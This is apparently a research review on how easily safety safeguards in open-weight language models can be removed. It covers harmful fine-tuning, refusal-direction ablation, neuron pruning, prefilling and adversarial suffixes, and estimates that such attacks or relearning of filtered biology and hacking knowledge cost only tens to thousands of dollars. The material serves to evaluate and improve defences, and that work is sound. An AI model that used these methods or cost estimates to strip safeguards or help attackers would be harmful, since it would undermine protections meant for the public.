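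All but one of the fifteen work by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Harmful loss measures how badly the model predicts compliant answers to harmful requests, so an attacker wants it low. Capability loss measures how badly it does on ordinary tasks, and safety loss how badly it predicts refusals of harmful requests. Each of these defences starts from

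alignment loss = safety loss + capability loss

and adds something to represent a future attacker. Zloczower and colleagues sort these additions into four templates. In the table, "weight" means a number that sets how much a term counts.

| Template | What the developer makes as small as possible | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The worst alignment loss that any small disturbance of the model can cause + weight × capability loss | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
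| Erasing harmful information | Alignment loss − weight × harmful loss + weight × useful structure left in the activity on harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | Alignment loss + weight × a penalty measured after a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Coupling trap | Alignment loss + a term that ties harmful learning to lost capability | SEAM, SDD |

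A robust basin is a region of possible weights in which the model stays safe, so small changes to the weights don't make it unsafe. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training and trains it to refuse anyway. LoX, the one defence that doesn't change the loss, aims for the same result without further training by exaggerating the main changes that safety training has already made. RepNoise, from the second template, pushes the model's activity on harmful text towards random noise, so later fine-tuning has less to build on.

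Look-ahead defences simulate harmful fine-tuning during training. Booster simulates one step and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss. TAR simulates longer attacks. CTRAP also simulates one step, but then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, which makes it a self-destruction defence. Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short biographies in *Self-Destructing Models*. Despite that title, Zloczower and colleagues class MLAC as anchoring, because it keeps the harmful loss high and isn't designed to degrade general ability.

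The coupling trap needs no simulation. SEAM trains the model so that any change that lowers the harmful loss tends to raise the capability loss. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that an attacker who trains this behaviour away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Each template protects the model against an attacker who disturbs it only slightly, relies only on features that existed at release, or trains for a limited number of steps. Nobody can enforce these limits after release, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that a defence that works early in an attack will work less well as the attack continues.

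### What longer training does to the defences

They tested the prediction on Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, which cover every template except the second. They applied each defence to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Then they fine-tuned each defended model, and an undefended copy of each original, on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

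They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests, and capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. They call the resulting graphs cost curves because they show how harmful an attacker makes the model with a given amount of training.

Harmfulness ended higher than it began in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the count alone is weak evidence. But on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three epochs of training. In most runs, harmfulness also rose within the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many defences didn't delay the rise much either.

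The attacks did not always reduce capability, either. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama 2 defended by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP was supposed to make Zephyr collapse under the same treatment, but harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss of about 13% is slightly more than *TamperBench* allows for an attack to count as successful, though *TamperBench* uses different tests.

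All this training takes little compute. In each full run, the model trained on 27,000 examples, counting repeats, or at most about 14 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that requires at most about 6.6 × 10^17 operations, by the formula in the previous section. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish in under two hours.

VAA, which disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the safety examples that the model forgets most easily, held on one model, Zephyr. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. But the defended model started with a capability of 0.425, against 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the developer would have given up more than a third of the measured capability before any attack. At the highest learning rate, capability ended at 0.378. On Qwen3 at that rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before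 falling to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would gain little from such a model, but a developer who wants to release a useful one could hardly call this a success.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples and one kind of fine-tuning. They chose the settings for four of the defences using the same questions they later used to measure capability, so those capability tests weren't independent. They adapted SAM-unlearning to refusals, although it was designed to make a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their early measurements come from the start of a long run, when the learning rate was still rising, so they may overstate how much training an attacker would need in a run planned to be short.

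*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces a defence called BECON and compares it with RepNoise and TAR. According to the paper, BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, and under the strongest attacks, models protected by any of the three defences end up similarly harmful. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier tests of RepNoise and TAR in which changing only the random seed, or the software used for training, could overturn the original conclusions.

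### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

*TamperBench* varies the kind of attack and its settings, whereas the cost curves vary the length of one attack. Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to each of 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. Two attacks used benign fine-tuning to imitate accidents. Six used harmful fine-tuning, including one in other languages and three that trained the model to comply with requests in particular jailbreak formats. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it answered, without changing the weights.

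Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on capability loss. With nine attacks, that is up to 360 attempts per model.

All 21 models had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 in their worst result. Some had little safety to lose, including pretrained models without post-training and a Mistral chat model that already scored 0.64 before any attack. But the more informative cases also failed, namely the models with substantial safety training and the five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened specifically against attack.

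Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, harmfulness averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, not far below the worst case of 0.86 to 0.90, so an attacker who chose a less effective kind of fine-tuning would usually still succeed, given a similar search for settings. Disturbing the models' internal activity was the exception and was much less effective on models of this size. Benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, to an average of 0.35 for the undefended Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights.

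Larger models were not more resistant either. In a smaller trial, harmful fine-tuning on 64 examples brought the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Qwen3 reached 0.86 with 32 billion weights and 0.81 with 8 billion. The larger models may have scored higher partly because their answers were better, since specific and convincing answers receive higher grades.

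Among the hardened versions of Llama 3, only TAR lowered the worst case noticeably, by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the exam, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. About 8 percentage points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. One of the two, Booster, cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on the Qwen3 model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a pretrained Llama 3 model. Against the full-strength attack, every version still ended with a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

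The difference suggests that defences that fail on open-weight models may still be useful on services where the provider limits the training. A customer of such a service who hides a few harmful examples in otherwise harmless data is much more like the weak attacker than someone who has downloaded the weights is.

These results agree with other outside tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best methods for keeping a model from relearning what it was made to forget survive several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when people other than their inventors attack them. Developers often report that their own defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

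Few model developers publish comparable tests of their own releases. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues want such tests to cover everything a later user might do to the weights, including pruning, compression and merging with other models. They conclude that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range of changes.

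### Making refusal redundant

If refusal fails because it depends on too few components, a developer could try to make it depend on more. Coalson and Hong's method does this in rounds. The first round finds a direction whose suppression stops the model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction suppressed. The next round finds another direction and suppresses both during training. After ten rounds, the model should have several pathways that can each produce a refusal. The training also includes harmless requests, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

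On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the pathways did back each other up. Suppressing all ten training directions together raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained another model while suppressing only the latest direction in each round, so it could keep relying on the earlier ones. Suppressing that model's ten directions raised the rate to 97%. The model therefore has to learn to refuse without the other directions, and finding many of them is not enough.

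An attacker can also search the finished model for a new direction to suppress. When Coalson and Hong tried this, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with one search method and 17% with another, compared with over 90% on the original Llama 3.

The redundancy also helped against bypasses. Across five models and six kinds of attack through the prompt, the average success rate was 1.6%, a reduction of at least 90% on each model. The rate for the best competing defence was 2.1%, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Coalson and Hong's models also complied with more harmless requests, 88.5% on average compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the competing defences.

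In a prefilling attack, someone writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. This still worked on the hardened Llama 3 model 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, although hardening greatly reduced the attack's success on three of the other models. Llama 3 could refuse through several independent pathways, but its safety still depended on how its answer began.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply a similar idea to neurons, the individual units in a network layer. Earlier attacks had shown that pruning a small share of neurons, by setting their weights to zero, can remove refusals with little effect on other abilities. Like direction ablation, pruning requires access to the weights but no training. The paper's defence, ABS-Align, finds the neurons that such an attack would target and gradually switches them off, the most important first, while training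 the model to prefer safe answers. It switches them all back on at the end, by which time other parts of the model have learned to refuse.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the ABS-Align defence on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The pruning attack works in rounds and normally stops after five. On the undefended models, it reached average StrongREJECT scores of 0.71–0.81, counting the best answer to each request from any round. Against the hardened models, an attacker who knew about the defence ran fifteen rounds and reached only 0.25–0.39, despite having more rounds to choose from. ABS-Align also reduced the scores for direction ablation, an attack it hadn't trained against, from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30.

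Part of this gain comes from the extra safety training alone. On the Gemma model, the five-round attack scored 0.71 with no defence and 0.52 after the same training without any pruning. It scored 0.50 when randomly chosen neurons were switched off and 0.23 against the full method, so targeting the right neurons accounts for more than half of the improvement. The method had little effect on ordinary use. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 1% and 4%, and most capability scores moved by only a few points.

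The simple adaptive attack in this test pruned more neurons but found them by the same method. On the hardened Qwen3 model, an attack that found neurons by a different method scored 0.44 even without adapting to the defence, compared with 0.29 for the adaptive attack. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test prefilling and explicitly exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. Coalson and Hong report no test of harmful fine-tuning either.

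This omission matters most because someone who holds the weights will use whichever attack takes the least compute. Redundancy may block direction ablation and pruning, which take almost none, but an attacker could still fine-tune the model in a few hours on one chip, according to the cost curves. Redundancy also may not slow fine-tuning much, since each training step can weaken every pathway that contributes to a refusal at once. ReFAT, one of the hardened Llama 3 models in *TamperBench*, was trained with simulated suppression of its refusal directions, and under harmful fine-tuning it did no better than the undefended model. This is not a direct test of redundancy, because the training strengthened the existing mechanism without building independent ones.

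## What does it cost to put back knowledge that was filtered out of pretraining?

Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly because the model has already learned the answers it refuses to give. If the developer has kept the relevant facts out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to find text that contains them and train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured how much harder this is, using models the team trained from scratch.

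### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers wanted models that knew little of the biology behind biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on subjects such as virology and the history of bioterrorism, as a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous facts. The exam's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects for experiments in making models forget such material.

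The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. A language model read about 15,000 of the papers and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. This takes only a simple text search, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass. In tests the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but in the more varied of two test sets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

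The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain the unwanted biology and removes those that score above a threshold. This keeps harmless documents that the keyword list alone would have removed.

Pretraining had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it added the classifier and removed 4.96% of documents.

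Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. The share of chip time was much larger, presumably because the filtering used the chips far less efficiently. The filtering run occupied 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 GPU-hours, which is over 18% of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours it took to train one model. However, a developer only has to filter the data once and can train several models on the filtered text.

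### What the filtered models did not know

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers made up for the removed text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.

They couldn't use the exam as it stood, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of it right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model isn't shown the options, and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

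| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology exam without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology exam with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four tests of general ability | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the options were hidden, but scored 9 or 10 points above it when they were visible. Either some knowledge got through the filter or the remaining questions still contain clues. Extra training on other multiple-choice questions raised both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so lack of practice with exams doesn't explain the gap between them. General ability hardly changed.

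Even the unfiltered model scores modestly. The team stopped training once that model reached about 50% on the full exam. On the version without guessable questions, the similarly sized Llama 3.1 chat model scores 64.6%. The models also had no post-training as assistants. The exam tests recall of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

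To put the knowledge back, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the collected papers for two passes, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. For comparison, they did the same with unfiltered models whose knowledge they had suppressed by circuit breaking. This is a kind of post-training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful content.

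*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. The longest attack in earlier studies of this kind was 3,000 steps, and most were much shorter.

The test favoured the attack, because the papers included those the exam's makers had used to write questions. It also favoured the filter, because the filter's keyword list came from the same collection. A developer who has to guess which facts an attacker will want wouldn't have such a well-matched list.

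Repeating the procedure with ordinary encyclopedia articles showed the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge more clearly. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working on the unfiltered models. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, so training on almost anything can disturb whatever holds it back. A model that never learned the facts can't learn them from articles that don't contain them. This gives filtering an advantage over refusal training for companies that adapt open-weight models to their own documents, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusal training.

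### The attacker's bill

By the formula for ordinary fine-tuning, one run of the attack takes

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

This is about twenty times the compute of the largest full run in Zloczower and colleagues' tests of refusal defences, but only 0.06% of what the same formula gives for pretraining the model. In Henderson and colleagues' terms, the released model still gives an attacker an enormous compute advantage, saving more than 99.9% of the work of training a new one.

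The team reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. A company described by Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, paid $13,200 a month for four H200s, or about $4.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the attacks would cost about $150 in GPU rental.

The 17 hours may cover all four runs together. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the figure this way in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and estimate that a single run that updates all the weights costs about $50. Either reading is possible, because both imply speeds below the 558 trillion operations a second that the team's H100 chips reached during pretraining. Each chip would have averaged about 100 trillion if one run took 34 GPU-hours, or about 410 trillion if it took a quarter of that.

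It is also uncertain whether $150 would pay for full recovery. *Deep Ignorance* presents the 10,000 steps as an attack that the models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance would take at most that many. If *Deep Ignorance* is right, full recovery costs more than $150, though probably not by enough to matter. Even fifty runs to find good settings would cost less than $8,000.

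### Is data the bottleneck?

The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not much. An attacker who has the chips, code and skill for 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They argue that the real obstacle is collecting good text to train on. The makers of WMDP reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams, so the researchers infer that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts.

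That would make data hundreds of times as expensive as compute, but the $200,000 is a poor estimate of the attacker's cost. Besides the papers, it paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and it covered subjects other than biology. The papers had already been published, so the collection's value lies mostly in the selection. But WMDP is deliberately a mild proxy, and text that explains how to do something truly dangerous may be much harder to obtain or to recognise as correct. The real cost could be well above or well below $200,000. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and the harm done by fine-tuning on it is not well understood.

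The data needed to restore filtered knowledge is easy to get for protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict things like how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights after removing all viral proteins and their close relatives from the data. The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability. The most expensive recovery took between 12 and 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most of them are public.

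The same study also gives some support to the view that data matters. Models pretrained without one family of viruses learned little about it from the other families, so an attacker needs sequences from that family. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data. This wouldn't fully prevent an attacker from restoring what filtering removed. On the task of predicting the effects of mutations, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins brought it 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's score before any such fine-tuning.

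So compute is not the bottleneck in either field, and data is a bottleneck only where the text is scarce or an expert has to select it. Even then, an attacker has to put together a good dataset only once and can reuse it on every later model.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Someone who has the right text doesn't have to train the model on it at all. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each of which a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them. (Circuit breaking did impair that ability, but not once an attacker had also fine-tuned the model.)

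This bypass takes very little compute. A model of this size uses about 4 × 10^12 operations to read a 300-token abstract, so an attacker could have it do so about three million times with the compute of one fine-tuning run. Connecting the model to a search tool would supply the text automatically.

*Deep Ignorance* points out that the model adds little for an attacker who can find the relevant documents, because they could also read them. That argument is strongest when one passage contains the answer, as in this test. It is weaker when the answer has to be pieced together from many papers that the user couldn't follow. A capable model might be able to do that, but this test couldn't show either way, because its models were small and had no training as assistants. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given can even be useful when the model is hosted, because the provider could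 connect it to a specialist database for vetted users only.

### Larger models and other filters

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of a filter changes with model size. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving biology. One filter dropped whole documents. The other replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, so a mostly non-medical page lost only its medical passages. The token filter reduced medical ability as much as the document filter did, with less damage to biology.

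Both filters worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with individual tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For the model trained with whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios measure how far behind filtering leaves a model. Catching up by fine-tuning takes much less compute than making up that difference in pretraining, because the model has already learned language and related subjects. In the fine-tuning test, token removal took 13 times as much training to undo as a standard unlearning method called RMU, while document removal took only 1.5 times as much.

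A developer could filter a subject out of pretraining and still train the model to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, a model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because the filtered model only has to tell subjects it has seen from subjects it hasn't, which is fairly easy.

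Besides filtering out text, *Deep Ignorance* tried to counter the knowledge directly by mixing plausible falsehoods about biology into the last phase of pretraining. This slowed relearning slightly on one test but often raised the models' biology scores, perhaps because even false text taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with a simpler method. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the training data but set aside the most clearly medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion weights, a model trained on filtered data alone needed 0.10 million tokens,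 roughly the length of a novel. Applying RMU to that model raised this to 0.15 million. Using the reverse steps during training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much as filtering alone. These steps caused almost no loss of performance on general text and some loss in biology. Their advantage grew with model size, from about threefold on the smallest model.

The amount is so small that multiplying it by twenty still leaves very little. The table compares the three studies. Its first two rows assume that a chip sustains 100 trillion operations a second and rents for $4.50 an hour.

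| Model | Fine-tuning text | Share of pretraining text | Operations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights, filter only | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | 6 × 10^14 | under 1 cent |
| The same, with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.01% | 1.3 × 10^16 | 16 cents |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion weights | 305 million | 0.06% | 1.3 × 10^19 | about $40 to $150 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights, proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | $47 to $79 |

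The amounts of text differ by a factor of about 10,000, and model size explains little of that. The studies also differ in what they count as recovery. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, long before it could pass an exam on their contents. *Deep Ignorance* used an exam, and its figure covers all the text used in the attack, whereas the other two studies stopped counting when the model caught up. The number of tokens needed to restore filtered knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how recovery was tested.

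It is also unclear whether filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. It was in the protein models, where recovery took at most 0.44 × 10^18 operations with 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 with 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10^18 with 3 billion. The larger models learned faster from each step, but the filter had also left them further behind, and the second effect was stronger. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models, where the fine-tuning needed shrank as a proportion of pretraining as the models grew. Part of the disagreement arises because their larger models had more pretraining, whereas all the protein models were pretrained on the same number of tokens. That can't explain all of it, because in Glarou and Jaggi's text models, the absolute number of tokens needed after filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as the models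 grew ninefold.

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of restoring filtered knowledge could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models. None of these experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many.

### Filters in released models

Developers already filter the training data of models they release. Maiwald and colleagues give two examples from biology. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. A separate study they cite found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Several makers of leading language models have also said they filter harmful material, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, as of 2025 none had given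 precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the weights to follow by 4 November, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released model still gained about 48 points, compared with about 57 for the version without the cuts.

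The 9.5-point loss is similar in size to the drops in the biology scores. But with the options hidden, the biology score fell to chance level, while K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of the hacking tasks. The difference has at least two likely causes. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what the older model had already learned. Finding a flaw in a program also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and which makes K3.1 Pro one of the best open-weight models at coding.

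InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, adds that besides filtering pretraining text, Moonshot removed cyber material from the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. An attacker who wanted the full 90.5% might therefore have to build practice tasks as well as collect text. Moonshot's scores measure the model before any attack, so they don't show how much work that would take.

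Larger models cost more to fine-tune. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion for any one token. If K3.1 Pro is built the same way, fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, 15 times as many as for the 6.9-billion-weight model. At the same price per operation, this would cost roughly $600 to $2,300. Running the model at all would be harder. At two bytes per weight, it would fill 5.6 terabytes, the combined memory of about 40 H200 chips, and ordinary fine-tuning would need several times more. Tse and colleagues expect this need for hardware and expertise to limit misuse of the largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups. This protection comes from the model's size, so it would be much the same if Moonshot had filtered nothing.

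An attacker may be able to recover about half of the performance lost to the cuts without any training, by downloading a rival open-weight model. Moonshot reports that one such model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solves 85.7% of the same tasks.

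## Does safe behaviour taught during pretraining resist removal?

To prevent harms that need no special facts, such as threats, developers depend on the model's propensity to refuse, which normally comes from post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach it during pretraining instead. They argued that post-training hides the unsafe habits a model picks up in pretraining rather than erasing them, so a model trained from the start on careful treatments of dangerous subjects should have fewer of those habits.

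### A safer version of the web

Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, first scored web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models rated a sample, and the team trained a small classifier on 10,000 of its ratings. A larger language model, given written instructions, scored the pages separately. Each page got the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags some harmless ones. Scoring was error-prone. The team tried and dropped a Llama model that gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, with self-harm and radiation exposure listed as the reasons.

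Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption and an empty comment section. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

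For the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes offers an alternative. For variety, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. They also turned the dialogues into articles that make the same moral points, and called these articles moral education.

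The last component is the harmfulness tag, a special token that the team inserted at a random 5% of positions in text that had scored as unsafe, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag indicates how unsafe the text has become. During decoding, SafeBeam uses this probability to drop the candidate continuations most likely to produce the tag. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

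Generating the training text takes a lot of compute. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 1.6 × 10^21 operations to generate 100 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it takes to pretrain a 1.7-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens. The developer can reuse the text, though, and generating it would take a much smaller share of the compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

### From 38.8% to 8.4%

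Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of these ingredients. All the models then got nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, though the tagged models also saw some tagged examples. At three points, the team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

Straight after pretraining, the model trained on ordinary data complied with harmful requests 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After post-training, every model looked safe. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school-level maths problems unrelated to safety. The ordinary model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained models got only slightly worse. The ordinary model's rate must have been around 10% before this fine-tuning, which is higher than the "near-zero" rate the paper describes.

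The team added one ingredient at a time. For each version, the table shows the attack success rate after the maths training and, where the paper gives it, the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
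| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% | |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% | |

Leaving out the harmful pages and changing nothing else made the model less safe. Each measure added after that made it safer. General ability hardly changed, although the score on maths problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

SafeBeam can't work without the tag, so the figures from 38.8% down to 20.0% come from ordinary decoding. The paper credits the 8.4% to tagged pretraining without naming the decoding method alongside that figure. It was probably measured with SafeBeam, because the tag's main purpose is to let decoding steer away from it. If so, anyone who runs the open weights with ordinary decoding may see a rate closer to the untagged model's 20.0%.

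Maini and colleagues also tested whether tags need to be introduced during pretraining. After maths training, the rate was about 8% for a model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for one with ordinary pretraining and tags only in post-training. They read this as a nearly fourfold advantage for pretraining, but the two models seem to differ in more than the timing of the tags, since the 8% model apparently also had the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. A fairer comparison sets each model against its own untagged version. Tags in pretraining cut the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, and tags in post-training cut it from 38.8% to about 30%. Early tags still reduced the rate more, by 12 points against 9, and the difference is clearer as a proportion.

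A model could also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. The team checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in refusals, though the paper's introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness.

The maths test imitates an accident, and surviving it is a real advantage over post-training alone, but an attacker doesn't train on maths problems.

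### When the teaching should start

If early teaching makes the behaviour last, developers need to know how early it must start. Much of the same team studied this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied only when they introduced the safety material: at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on safe pages, so the "never" model was trained on filtered data rather than the ordinary web.

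The researchers repeated the earlier study's tests and added one with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters found using gradient attacks. The table gives the safest starting point for models trained with all the ingredients.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 20% | 0% |
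| Adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model that never saw the material was the least safe straight after pretraining, which agrees with the first study's poor result for training on safe pages alone. When the material was introduced made the most difference after the maths training.

Sam and colleagues summarise their results as favouring an early start. That fits SafeBeam, which depends on how well the model has learned to connect the tag with harm. They also trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using only the model's internal activity, and it did best on models that had seen tags from the beginning. But under ordinary sampling, which is the relevant case for open-weight models, it was better to let the model read safe text for a while first.

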